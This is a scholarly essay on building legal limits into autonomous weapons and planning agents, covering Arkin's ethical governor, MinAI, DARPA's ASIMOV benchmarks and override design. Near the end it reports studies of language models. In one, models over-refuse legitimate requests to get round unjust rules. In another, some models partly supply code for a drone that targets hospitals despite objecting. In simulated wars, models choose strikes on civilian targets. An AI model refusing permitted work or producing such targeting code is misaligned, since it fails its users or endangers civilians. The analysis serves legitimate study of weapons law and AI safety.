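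According to O'Keefe and colleagues, replacing people with AI henchmen removes two restraints. The first is that people fear punishment for what they do in office, and software cannot be punished in that way. The second is that anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Kafr Qasim supports the second point more than the first, because the officers who let the workers pass did so before any court had ruled on such an order.

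The proposal only partly applies to weapons. O'Keefe and colleagues set robotics aside as a separate field, though they mention that government AI agents might operate military drones and name the military as an area with high potential for abuse. They are unsure which laws an agent should follow, and would consider letting it take some legal risks. Above all, their agents must be able to find legal texts, reason about them and apply them to new facts, and a munition that compares radar signals with a stored library can do none of this.

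The proposal suits the software that might prepare the munition's mission much better than it suits the munition itself. If a commander dictates the order in Case C to a planning agent, the agent receives the incriminating words, which never reach the munition. It could then refuse to compile the profile, as a conscientious staff officer would. A commander could evade this by withholding the reason and asking only for a broad vehicle profile, but that would also work on a staff officer.

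O'Keefe and colleagues would also make AI agents "legal actors", with legal duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this their central innovation. It is hard to reconcile with the principle, which states accepted in 2019, that accountability for weapons cannot pass to machines. But armies could adopt the design requirement without making weapons legal actors. The state would keep all the duties, including a duty to field only software that refuses certain orders. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that their proposal should change the ordinary rules on liability for harm that agents cause, so the commander in Case C would remain just as guilty.

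The requirement would also need a test. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before giving AI agents government power, governments should verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed to break it. For weapons, the obvious time to check this is during the legal review a state conducts before adopting them. The reviewer would then have to examine how the weapon responds to criminal orders as well as lawful ones.

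### Errors, deception and overrides

Software that can refuse criminal orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones, and if criminal orders are rare, most of its refusals may be mistaken. Suppose a force issues 1,000 attack orders, one of them criminal. If the software blocks that one and 2 per cent of the other 999, it makes about 20 mistaken refusals for every justified one. Operators who have seen 20 false alarms will look for a way to switch the feature off. The feature may still be worthwhile, because failing to destroy a radar is usually a much smaller loss than killing civilians on a crowded road, but it must very rarely block lawful orders if soldiers are to tolerate it.

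A few years ago, language models reasoned about law poorly enough to make this a serious worry. O'Keefe and colleagues report a 2023 benchmark on which models recalled legal rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time, although GPT-4 applied given rules to facts correctly in 82.2 per cent of cases. They rely on the trend rather than these scores, which come from models several generations old. For a weapon, though, better legal reasoning solves the smaller part of the problem. The rule against attacking civilian vehicles is well known, but a munition may misjudge whether the vehicle in front of it is civilian.

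An enemy can also exploit a refusal. If a munition breaks off its attack whenever its camera detects a red cross, the enemy has a reason to paint red crosses on its radar trucks. That would misuse the emblem, and Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning protected status, for example by pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. Soldiers face the same tricks but become suspicious after the first ambush, whereas a fixed rule keeps failing the same way on every munition with that software until somebody changes it.

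The natural remedy is an override that lets a person tell the munition that these particular trucks are not ambulances. But the commander in Case C could use it too, so an override that the commander controls alone protects nobody from that commander. Without any override, the army could not use the munition against trucks painted to look like ambulances. The most promising solution is to give the override to someone outside the commander's direct authority, such as a legal adviser at a higher headquarters, and to record each use. This takes time, and two officers can conspire, but it restores something like the need for several people to cooperate in a crime.

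### Who decides what the weapon refuses

Whoever writes the refusal rules acquires some of the commander's power. A commander answers to a government, while an engineer may work for a private supplier, perhaps in another country. O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this concern by arguing that a democratic society has better grounds for building its enacted laws into AI than for building in a developer's values. Their argument supports a munition that refuses to attack marked hospitals, because states themselves made that rule, but not refusals that a supplier added because it disapproved of a particular war.

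A government that controls the software and wants to commit a crime can have the refusal removed from every munition at once, but it can't change the consciences of a hundred thousand soldiers that quickly. Machine refusal is therefore a better safeguard against a rogue commander than against a criminal state, and an army that relied on it entirely would have fewer independent checks than an army of people.

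Programmers may also settle legal questions that lawyers still dispute, such as what a white flag means, because every munition would apply the answer they chose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for AI agents, defined broadly enough to include autonomous weapons, that could reduce part of this problem. Digital legal instruments would govern an agent while it runs, and can give effect to legislation and court decisions as they stand at the time of each act. This would help when the law changes, provided the update reaches the agent, which enemy jamming may prevent. Experts' disagreements about what the same law means would remain unresolved.

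A better way to handle such disputes may be to limit a machine's duty to refuse orders as the law limits a soldier's. Soldiers have to refuse an order only when it is manifestly illegal. A machine with the same limit would refuse to deliberately attack civilians, people who have plainly surrendered and marked medical units, but would leave people to judge the military value of a bridge or the status of a part-time fighter. Software that blocked attacks on debatable grounds would have more authority than the law gives a soldier. In doubtful cases, the machine could still ask for confirmation, as a soldier may.

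### A weapon that may only hold back

Many of these objections seem weaker if the weapon's legal software can stop an attack but never start one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" works roughly this way. The munition would strike only if a person had ordered that kind of strike and the software found no legal bar to it. Given the same orders, adding the software could therefore only reduce the strikes carried out. If the software mistook a bus for a tank, the bus would be in no more danger than from a munition without the software.

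This is a real advantage, but only if the orders stay the same. A careful commander with a simple munition might load only radar signatures, because anything broader would be too dangerous near a road. With a munition that supposedly spares civilians, the same commander may load vehicles as well and trust the software to exclude civilian ones. Each strike then goes ahead because the software found no reason to block it, so a check meant to prevent strikes is now used to permit them. If the software mistakes a bus for a tank, it kills people whom the simpler munition would have spared. The advantage remains only if people choose the target profile, area and hours as carefully as they would without the software.

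Withholding fire can also cause deaths. If a ship's defensive gun wrongly classifies an incoming missile as a civilian aircraft, the crew may die. Villagers may die if a munition withholds fire when ground troops need it to protect their village from attack. And a commander whose accurate munition does not fire may turn to artillery, which has no legal software and hits more of the surroundings. The strength of the case for a withhold-only rule therefore depends on what happens after a refusal. The case is much stronger for a munition that attacks radars that will still be there the next day than for the ship's gun, where it is weak.

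### The freedom to spare

The munition in Case D has no legal ground for refusal, so a rule limited to unlawful attacks would let it fire on the bathers. Shany and Shereshevsky think that this kind of killing reveals a separate objection to autonomous weapons. They grant for the sake of argument that such weapons may obey IHL better than soldiers do. Their argument then runs as follows:

- IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them.
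- Soldiers and others in the chain of command can therefore decide not to attack, whether out of compassion, for a moral reason or on an impulse they could not explain.
- An autonomous weapon without human control over the targeting decision has no such freedom, and may turn the selective use of permitted force into the constant use of all of it.
- Being able to refrain is part of human dignity, and so is living among others who are able to. This applies both to the soldiers who might shoot and to the people they might shoot.

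They conclude that these weapons can damage human dignity without breaking a single rule on targeting.

Their main illustrations come from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which collects stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not fire because he was bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun. One story is George Orwell's, from the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along its top, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admits that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also held his fire because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". Walzer thinks that such refusals are central to the rules of war, although no rule demands them, because they recognise the enemy as a person whose life has the same value as one's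 own.

What matters to Shany and Shereshevsky is that the outcome stays open until somebody chooses. They do not want to rest their case on compassion, because soldiers also feel anger and hatred. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus had similarly argued in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) that the ability not to shoot is a central part of human agency that robots lack.

However, an open outcome alone cannot be what matters. Suppose the munition's designers added a random number generator that made it spare one lawful human target in ten. The bathers would have some hope, nothing would be settled in advance, and fewer people would die. Yet hardly anyone would feel that humanity had returned to the battlefield. Unlike Orwell, the munition would not be responding to the person it spared. This brings the argument back towards compassion, or at least recognition, which Shany and Shereshevsky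 had hoped to avoid relying on.

Their view also has an odd consequence for software that recommends targets. They hold that a soldier who approves its recommendations keeps the relevant freedom, even if he defers to them heavily, because he could still say no. But an operator who approves targets from a list, without seeing what the people on it are doing, will never notice a detail like the trousers that might move him to mercy. If the value lies in recognising a fellow human being, a commander who watched the river before launching the munition came closer to doing that than this operator does.

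Shany and Shereshevsky allow that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh this objection, as it could their legal argument. They also concede that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken the objection, although its mercy would also follow a script. They see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that even a weapon that made no moral mistakes would be objectionable, because it could not act for moral reasons. They compare it with a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by the harm he does but kills only people he may permissibly kill. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to war. If we are right to object to him, they argue, we should also object to a machine that is equally unmoved.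 They accept that sufficiently good results could outweigh this objection.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's comparison, like the dignity argument, is weaker where the user has effectively chosen the target, because the user's motives are then the ones that count. The user leaves hardly any moral judgement to the munition when the target is an enemy radar on a closed site, but a great deal when the possible targets are men in a river.

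Their argument also applies differently to killing and to restraint. Killing someone requires a justification, and perhaps a person who acts on it, but leaving someone alone usually requires neither. The argument therefore gives no reason against a munition that refuses to attack civilians in Case C, even though the munition doesn't care about them. The people in the vehicles lose nothing if software spares them for no reason. The argument supports building legal limits into weapons, but it counts against the idea that a weapon which respects those limits may kill without a person's judgement.

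### Restraint by order and cruelty by choice

A user who wants the bathers spared can leave people out of the target profile. Armies have always ordered restraint through rules of engagement that are narrower than the law. An autonomous weapon uses the full legal permission to attack only if someone gives it a profile as wide as the law allows, so the third step of Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is more about how these weapons are used than about the weapons themselves. A limit that a commander sets in the profile may even be more dependable than a soldier's restraint, which can fail in anger.

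An order to spare certain people differs from Orwell's restraint because the commander has to think of the category beforehand. Orders can cover people who are asleep or unarmed, if a sensor can detect this, but they cannot cover a reason for mercy that nobody foresaw, such as the enemy soldier Orwell saw holding up his trousers as he ran. Whether that loss is large depends on how often soldiers spare people for such reasons, and the evidence is thin. The American military historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in combat fired their weapons. Later historians found little basis for his figures, and fear or confusion could explain a failure to fire as well as mercy can.

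Human freedom also allows soldiers to commit crimes. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller insists that anyone who counts soldiers' possible compassion against autonomous weapons must also count the cases in which soldiers show none and kill civilians on purpose. *Beyond the Ban* (2022), by Lena Trabucco and Heller, suggests that the debate tends to downplay human limitations. Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that they defend only the freedom to refrain, which no one can use to commit a crime. But an army can't deploy soldiers who have only that freedom, because a soldier who might spare a bather might also shoot a prisoner.

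Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, goes further and argues that human control may become unnecessary for compliance with IHL, or even reduce it. She is writing about future weapons that learn from experience and can process far more data than a person can. Her example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and soon surpassed human players. If a weapon could become similarly good at avoiding civilian harm, she argues, a general rule requiring a person to approve each attack beforehand, or to be able to override the weapon at any time, might lead to more civilian deaths. She would instead require the weapon's compliance with IHL to be as predictable as possible.

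Go is a poor model for judging proportionality. Its rules are fixed and every game ends with a clear winner, so a program can score millions of its own games without human help. There is no comparable way to score whether a strike was proportionate. A weapon designed only to minimise civilian harm would never fire, and once its designers add a military aim, they have to decide how much civilian harm to accept in pursuing it. Hua's point is more convincing for distinction, because people can often establish afterwards whether the weapon hit a tank or a bus.

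Her objection also applies much more to a person who can force a strike than to one who can only stop it. Someone who can force a strike that the software would have withheld may well make compliance worse, as the commander in Case C would. Someone who can only stop strikes cannot directly add an unlawful one, though waiting for approval may delay an attack until civilians arrive. This suggests requiring both the person and the software to approve each strike. If each would let through one unlawful strike in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would pass both. But if the same decoy fooled both, or the person merely trusted the software, the second check would add very little.

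In Case C, such an arrangement could stop the commander, unless the commander could remove the software's veto. In Case D, the software would not veto the attack, and the bathers' lives would depend on whether somebody was watching the river and willing to let them go.

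## Designs that build legal limits into weapons

A software veto can stop an unlawful strike only if its designers have described what makes the strike unlawful in terms that the weapon can check using its sensors and memory. Some parts of targeting law are much easier to describe this way than others. Arkin tried to encode most of targeting law in his ethical governor. Other designers would encode only the few prohibitions that can be checked with a camera, or would keep legal reasoning out of the weapon and have people limit what, where and when it may attack.

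### What can be written as a rule

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) contrasts a rule against driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a standard against driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers settle what the numerical limit means before anyone drives, but they leave much of the meaning of "excessive" to whoever later judges a particular journey in light of conditions such as fog, traffic and ice. A device in the car could enforce the numerical limit, but enforcing the standard would require something like a judge's grasp of the circumstances.

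Several limits on a weapon resemble the numerical speed limit.

| Limit | What the weapon checks | What people must decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Protected emblems | Whether the camera image contains a red cross or similar sign | Which signs count, and how certain a match must be |
| No-strike list | Whether the aim point lies on or near a listed place | Which places to list, and when to update the list |
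| Boundary | Its own position | Where the line runs |
| Time limit | Its clock | How long the situation will stay as expected |
| Target type | Whether a sensor reading matches a stored profile | Which types are military objectives in this area |

All of these limits still require judgement, which people exercise before launch and the weapon applies mechanically. A hospital may lose its protection if the enemy fires from it and ignores a warning, but it stays on the no-strike list until somebody removes it. That error is a cautious one, but if a school opened last month and nobody has listed it yet, the weapon could strike it and kill children. A boundary also fails when jamming prevents the munition from working out where it is, unless its designers made it stop attacking then.

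Excessive civilian harm, direct participation in hostilities and surrender are much harder to write as rules. There is no agreed way to weigh a radar's military value against the lives of bus passengers. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, civilians take a direct part in hostilities only if their act is likely to cause a certain level of harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A camera may detect a man digging beside a road at night, but whether he is laying a mine or clearing a drain depends on his purpose. Surrender would be easier to write as a rule if the parties agreed on a radio beacon that any munition would recognise, but without one, soldiers infer it from what people do with their hands and weapons and from what is happening around them.

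*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, draws a similar line. It treats any strike that a model selects on a purely civilian target as an apparent violation of distinction. It separately counts strikes on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military, because these strikes may be lawful and require an assessment of proportionality and precautions. A computer can count both kinds of strike once someone has labelled the targets, but the count doesn't show how many of the dual-use strikes were lawful.

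### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype that attempts both rules and standards. They named it after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it works in six steps:

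1. The weapon's perception software assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty. The certainty must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. The governor converts sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It does this afresh for every attack that the weapon proposes.
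3. It compares these statements with a list of active prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
4. If none applies, it looks for an obligation to attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Without one, it also blocks the attack.
5. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for the combination that destroys the target with the least collateral damage. It rejects any combination that would violate a prohibition or cause too much damage for a target of that importance.
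6. It either lets the attack proceed with the chosen weapon and position, or blocks it and reports which constraint was responsible.

The governor can therefore veto attacks and also chooses how to carry them out. Unusually, it requires an obligation to attack before it allows one, which makes restraint the default. Humanitarian law never demands an attack, so these obligations have to come from the mission's rules of engagement. In Case D, the munition would leave the bathing soldiers alone unless somebody had written an obligation that covered them. If somebody had, the governor could not treat the attack as optional.

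The prototype uses a table to judge proportionality. People rate the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5, and the software estimates whether collateral damage would be absent, low, medium or high. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Arkin and his co-authors stress that these values are hypothetical.

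If the commander's staff in Case B had rated the radar 4, and the software had classed the expected deaths on the bus as medium damage, the governor would have allowed the strike. It would have blocked the strike if they had rated the radar 2. The software only looks up the answer in a table. The people who rated the radar and filled in the table made the proportionality judgement before the bus arrived. The table also permits every category of damage against a level 5 target, whereas under the law harm can be excessive however important the target is.

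Arkin, Ulam and Duncan demonstrated the governor in a computer simulation of an armed drone that by default attacked every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings from the drone's 500-pound bomb, though people in the taxi might have died.

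The demonstration showed that the logic runs and gives the intended answers when its inputs are correct. It did not test whether a drone could recognise a funeral or a taxi. Arkin and colleagues call accurate target identification a major assumption of their research, though they expect technology to meet it eventually. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that before the governor can apply any rule about soldiers and civilians, something must classify people correctly, including civilians who have joined the fighting.

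The prototype also shows how a legal rule can change when somebody encodes it. The written cemetery constraint forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark, which is considerably broader. The report is also inconsistent about necessity. It first gives targets in the area a "relatively low" rating of 2, but in the convoy scenario it calls their necessity moderate. Raising the rating from 2 to 3 would have allowed the drone to cause medium rather than low collateral damage.

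People keep some control over the constraints. Each constraint has a switch that marks it as active and can record an operator's override. Prohibitions from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them requires two keys. The rules for a particular mission are stored in short-term memory. In Case C, the commander might therefore need an accomplice to remove the ban on attacking civilians, unless one operator could switch it off with an override.

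The governor runs its check only while a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. Each constraint includes a plain description of its legal origin, which a companion program, the responsibility advisor, can use to explain to the operator which constraints apply. If the army stored these explanations along with every override, investigators could find out who had switched off which prohibition. That would help establish responsibility in Case C, but in Case A the record might show only that the software had assigned 97 per cent confidence to a wrong result.

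The US Army Research Office funded the work. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, or whether, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

### Weapons that recognise protected signs

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, consider the governor too ambitious. They call it the most advanced prototype of "MaxAI", or maximally just AI, which must reason about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality. They instead propose "MinAI", in which a person or another system selects the target and the weapon's own software can only abort the strike. It does so if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender in the target area.

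This design needs far less interpretation than the governor, and it could improve ordinary guided missiles as well as autonomous weapons. Galliott and Scholz ask why a missile with an advanced seeker should not recognise a red cross and abort. They want states to make this capability a recommended standard in their legal reviews of new weapons. They also want the code and training images to be freely available, so that poorer countries could use them and everyone could test them.

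The word "unexpectedly" is meant to deal with enemies who paint red crosses on military trucks. If the targeting staff already know about the emblem and have established that it is fake, they can tell the weapon to expect it, and the strike proceeds. The weapon reacts only to what the staff did not know. It also logs what it did for later review, and the attacking force can check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross. This is sensible when the staff are honest, but the commander in Case C could tell the weapon to expect every emblem in the area.

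Enemies might also alter a symbol in ways that fool only software. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling wear and tear to stop signs, and image-recognition software classified every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed sign. When another team repeated the test with software that locates a sign within a scene before identifying it, the software recognised every stop sign. The second team attributed the original result partly to the first experiment's use of hand-cropped pictures. Galliott and Scholz think it would be difficult to fool such software from every angle and distance and in all lighting, but accept that more research is needed.

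A larger limitation is that most civilians carry no protective sign. In Case C, MinAI might spare an ambulance but let the munition destroy the family cars around it. In Case B the bus would be no safer, and in Case A a weather station would be safe only if someone had listed it as a protected site. Galliott and Scholz suggest that AI might also have prevented a guided bomb from hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed it. But a train displays no emblem, and a bridge may be a lawful target, so the weapon would have to recognise the train and assess whether the harm was acceptable, which goes well beyond the minimal design.

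The proposal is most useful as a supplement to human targeting because it covers a few mistakes that are terrible and relatively easy to detect. The 2021 paper *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* takes up the same distinction. It describes MinAI as able to make only "life" decisions and warns that MaxAI may not satisfy the human judgements that humanitarian law requires.

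### ASIMOV and the attempt to score weapons

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is trying to measure whether a weapon behaves acceptably instead of prescribing how to build it. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced that it had awarded seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The contracts are to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult military situations are and how ready autonomous systems are to handle them. The programme does not build weapons or design algorithms for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

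Arkin has returned to the problem with DARPA funding and co-authors from Lockheed Martin, one of the seven contractors. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a score with a number and an optional letter. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. The letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm or helping soldiers with hard choices, for example about child soldiers. The paper sets out a method and reuses the convoy scenario from 2009 but reports no test results.

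*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports results from work that DARPA also funded. Several of the researchers are at Kitware, another ASIMOV contractor. They broke five principles, such as reliability and traceability, into increasingly specific requirements until they had 135 things that a simulator could record. They then tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for and reported assets such as a mobile radar. The 215 test configurations differed in features such as how many civilians there were and how near they were.

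The drone classified civilians, enemies and other objects well, and it usually completed its mission. But it did badly at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in configurations the benchmark rated as easy. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present. The failure is unsurprising because the conditions they list for engaging a target concern how confidently and consistently the drone had identified it, and none concerns bystanders. The drone resembles a munition that can avoid Case A but not Case B.

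REBAR's scores need careful reading. The benchmark sets the difficulty of a test by its easiest relevant factor, so a drone that finds a vehicle in thick fog but in good daylight gets credit only for the daylight. This prevents exaggerated successes, but a failure in an "easy" test may have happened in conditions that were hard in every other respect. The benchmark also leaves failed items out of the score and records them in a separate confidence figure. In the paper's worked example, a system passes everything and scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. It then fails the easiest item, and its score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 66 per cent. The score alone would therefore make the worse run look better.

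Proportionality is harder to measure this way. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) consider how a simulation could combine several ethical measures into one. They work at the University of New South Wales, which also holds an ASIMOV contract. They acknowledge that there may be no satisfactory way to quantify proportionality, and they leave whatever they cannot measure to the commander. For everything else, they propose giving more weight to measures that vary more across scenarios. They accept that casualties should therefore count for less if they are high in every scenario.

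That makes sense for choosing among options, because a harm that is the same for every option gives no reason to prefer one. But proportionality also requires attackers to ask whether they may attack at all. If every available strike would kill 40 people on a bus, those deaths may be the decisive reason not to strike, even though they do not help the commander choose between bombs.

### Telling a machine what the commander wants

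DARPA describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of ASIMOV. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which defines this intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's "purpose, method and end state". The intent often also includes constraints, assumptions and resources. Under an approach called mission command, officers tell their subordinates what to achieve and leave much of how to do it to them, so that the subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan fails.

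A machine needs the same content in a form it can process. The drone in the REBAR experiments received approximate target locations, the age of that intelligence and a ranking of the targets. When the researchers changed only the ranking, the drone took a different route. It responded correctly to that part of the commander's intent, but a ranking does not include why one target matters more than another.

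For the radar munition, the purpose might be to protect aircraft in a corridor, the end state might be that no enemy radar operates there between eight and ten in the evening, and the constraints might be an area and a list of protected places. The commander's wording of the end state affects what the munition does. If the enemy switches off every radar for fear of attack, the corridor is safe without a strike. A munition instructed to "keep the radars silent" could then hold its fire, but it would go on searching if the instruction were "destroy radars". But the broader instruction leaves more for the software to work out, including whether silent radars are likely to stay silent.

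The main difficulty in extending mission command to weapons is that the more freedom a weapon has to decide how to achieve a purpose, the harder it is for the commander to foresee its strikes and assess their legality. Hepworth and colleagues judge that several principles of mission command apply only partly to machines. They still want to move from meaningful human control to "meaningful human command", because they think the idea of control assumes simple machines that people manage in detail. But for weapons that choose targets, detailed management has the advantage that somebody can check it against the law.

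One simple check is whether a system's lethal functions stay disabled in peacetime until it receives a verifiable message from an accountable authority. The Naval Postgraduate School's *simpleType dadmRiskElementNames*, a machine-readable list of risks for autonomous systems, includes this check as a question. According to the school's team, buyers can turn each such question into a "shall statement", a requirement they can write into a contract and test. Blycha and colleagues suggest making the whole mission plan a digital legal instrument. Both ideas could prevent a weapon from acting without authority, but neither helps when an authorised commander gives an unlawful instruction.

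### Limits on target, place, time and supervision

The alternative to legal reasoning inside the weapon is to make the weapon's task so narrow that people can do the reasoning. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, recommend combining three sorts of measure:

- limits on the weapon itself, including its targets and task, its area and period of operation, its effects, and a means of deactivating it;
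- control of the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them out during the operation;
- supervision by people who can intervene where necessary.

In their view, the law requires users to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and to be able to limit them. The measures do not depend on a particular technology, so they suit both a simple radar seeker and a system that runs on a language model. The munition would not need a concept of a civilian if the commander loaded only the signatures of military radars, confined it to a closed site, cut its operating time from two hours to 20 minutes and kept a video link open.

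These limits make the weapons less useful militarily. Armies want loitering munitions partly because they do not know where the enemy's radars are. If the staff know the site well enough to draw a tight boundary around it, an ordinary missile may be enough. An enemy who learns that the munition never operates near roads can also park its radars beside them. Arkin's approach could let weapons operate in such places, but only if the software can make the distinctions that the limits are meant to make unnecessary.

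Limits also don't stop the commander in Case C, who would choose a wide target profile and a busy area. An army could, however, combine limits with built-in prohibitions. A deactivation switch also has to work, and Diller and colleagues note that a simulation cannot measure how reliable the physical switch is.

### Case A in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the choice of area matters. Suppose an area contains 5 enemy radars and 500 civilian objects that could look like radars to a sensor. The munition's software flags 95 per cent of the radars and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian objects. On average it flags 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 radars and 500 × 0.01 = 5 civilian objects, so only about 49 per cent of its targets are radars.

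On a test range with equal numbers of radars and civilian objects, about 99 per cent of the software's targets would be radars. It does much worse in the example because civilian objects outnumber radars by 100 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many wrong targets. The commander therefore cannot judge the risk from the error rate alone and has to estimate what else is in the area.

| Invented situation | Radars flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Share of targets that are radars |
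|---|---|---|---|
| 5 radars, 500 civilian objects | 4.75 | 5 | 49% |
| 5 radars, 50 civilian objects | 4.75 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 5 radars, 500 civilian objects, false alarms cut to 0.1% | 4.75 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.5 radars on average, 50 civilian objects | 0.475 | 0.5 | 49% |

Choosing an area with a tenth as many civilian objects helps exactly as much as making the software's false alarms ten times rarer, and it may be far easier. But shrinking the area does not always lower the proportion of targets that are civilian. In the last row, the commander has cut the area to a tenth of its size when the radars and civilian objects were evenly spread over it. The expected number of mistakes falls from 5 to 0.5, but half the targets are still civilian. To lower that proportion, the commander has to remove civilian objects while keeping the radars, for example by drawing the boundary around a military site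 or excluding a town.

Search time matters for a similar reason. If the munition scanned all 500 civilian objects ten times and its errors were unrelated from one scan to the next, it would flag about 48 of them at least once. In practice the total would probably be lower because the errors would be related: a weather radar that looks hostile on one pass is likely to look hostile on the next. But a long search would still give the munition more chances to make mistakes, and more civilian objects might enter the area.

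Even in the 90 per cent case, the munition has about a 40 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 50 civilian objects if its errors are independent. The law sets no acceptable percentage. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) argues that critics who call autonomous weapons too unreliable hold them to a standard inconsistent with the principle of distinction. A mistake does not by itself breach that principle, but a commander who launched the munition expecting half its targets to be civilian could hardly claim to be directing the attack at military objectives.

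None of these percentages measures proportionality, because they are based on counts of objects in which an empty weather station and a crowded school are equal. They also leave out each radar's military value that evening and who is near it. In Case B, the munition finds a real radar, so the strike would count as a success even if it killed everyone on the bus.

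## What tests and battlefield records show

That calculation used invented error rates because armies rarely publish real ones. Researchers have mostly measured how language models respond when asked to plan or justify an attack, which is easier to study. Those answers differ from a weapon's behaviour because no sensor has to find anything and the scenario's writer has already established what the target is. The tests therefore bear most directly on planning software, such as an agent that might compile the munition's target profile, and only indirectly on the munition. Battlefield records do concern real weapons, but the people who compile them often cannot tell how a weapon came to hit a particular person or object.

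### Models that refuse unlawful requests

For *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 requests that violate rules in the ICRC's study of customary law, including one asking how to disguise soldiers as civilians. They put each request once to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025, and three language models voted on whether each answer counted as a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request, GPT-4o refused 98.8 per cent, and Mistral Large refused 88.8 per cent, the lowest rate of the eight.

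When Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its perfect score, it answered only 65.5 per cent of benign prompts. After Mavi and colleagues added a standing instruction listing acts the law prohibits and duties it imposes, the model answered 94.4 per cent of them, and the share of unlawful requests it refused with an explanation rose from 24.5 to 98.4 per cent.

It is hard to tell whether the models that refused were following the law or their developers' policies. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99.1 per cent of the requests and gave an explanation for fewer than 8 per cent. A bare "I can't help with that" is consistent with either. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that they were following policy. It tested models on requests to get round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception, none of them specifically about war. Models refused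 75.4 per cent of these requests. In most cases they discussed why the rule should not apply, but this did not stop them refusing. A planning agent with the same habit might refuse a legitimate request to attack trucks that the enemy had disguised with red crosses.

The models were less reliable when asked for code. One of Mavi and colleagues' prompts asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and call a function to launch a missile. The models objected, but some returned part of the code anyway. An objection in the accompanying text would not stop anyone from running the program. This test is the closest to Case C, where staff load a profile covering civilian vehicles.

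### Models that choose the targets

Refusal tests explicitly request a crime, but Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* examines what models do when nobody orders one. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulations of a 14-day air war, playing all six fictional countries in each one. Every day, each country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half the listed actions were strikes, including five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

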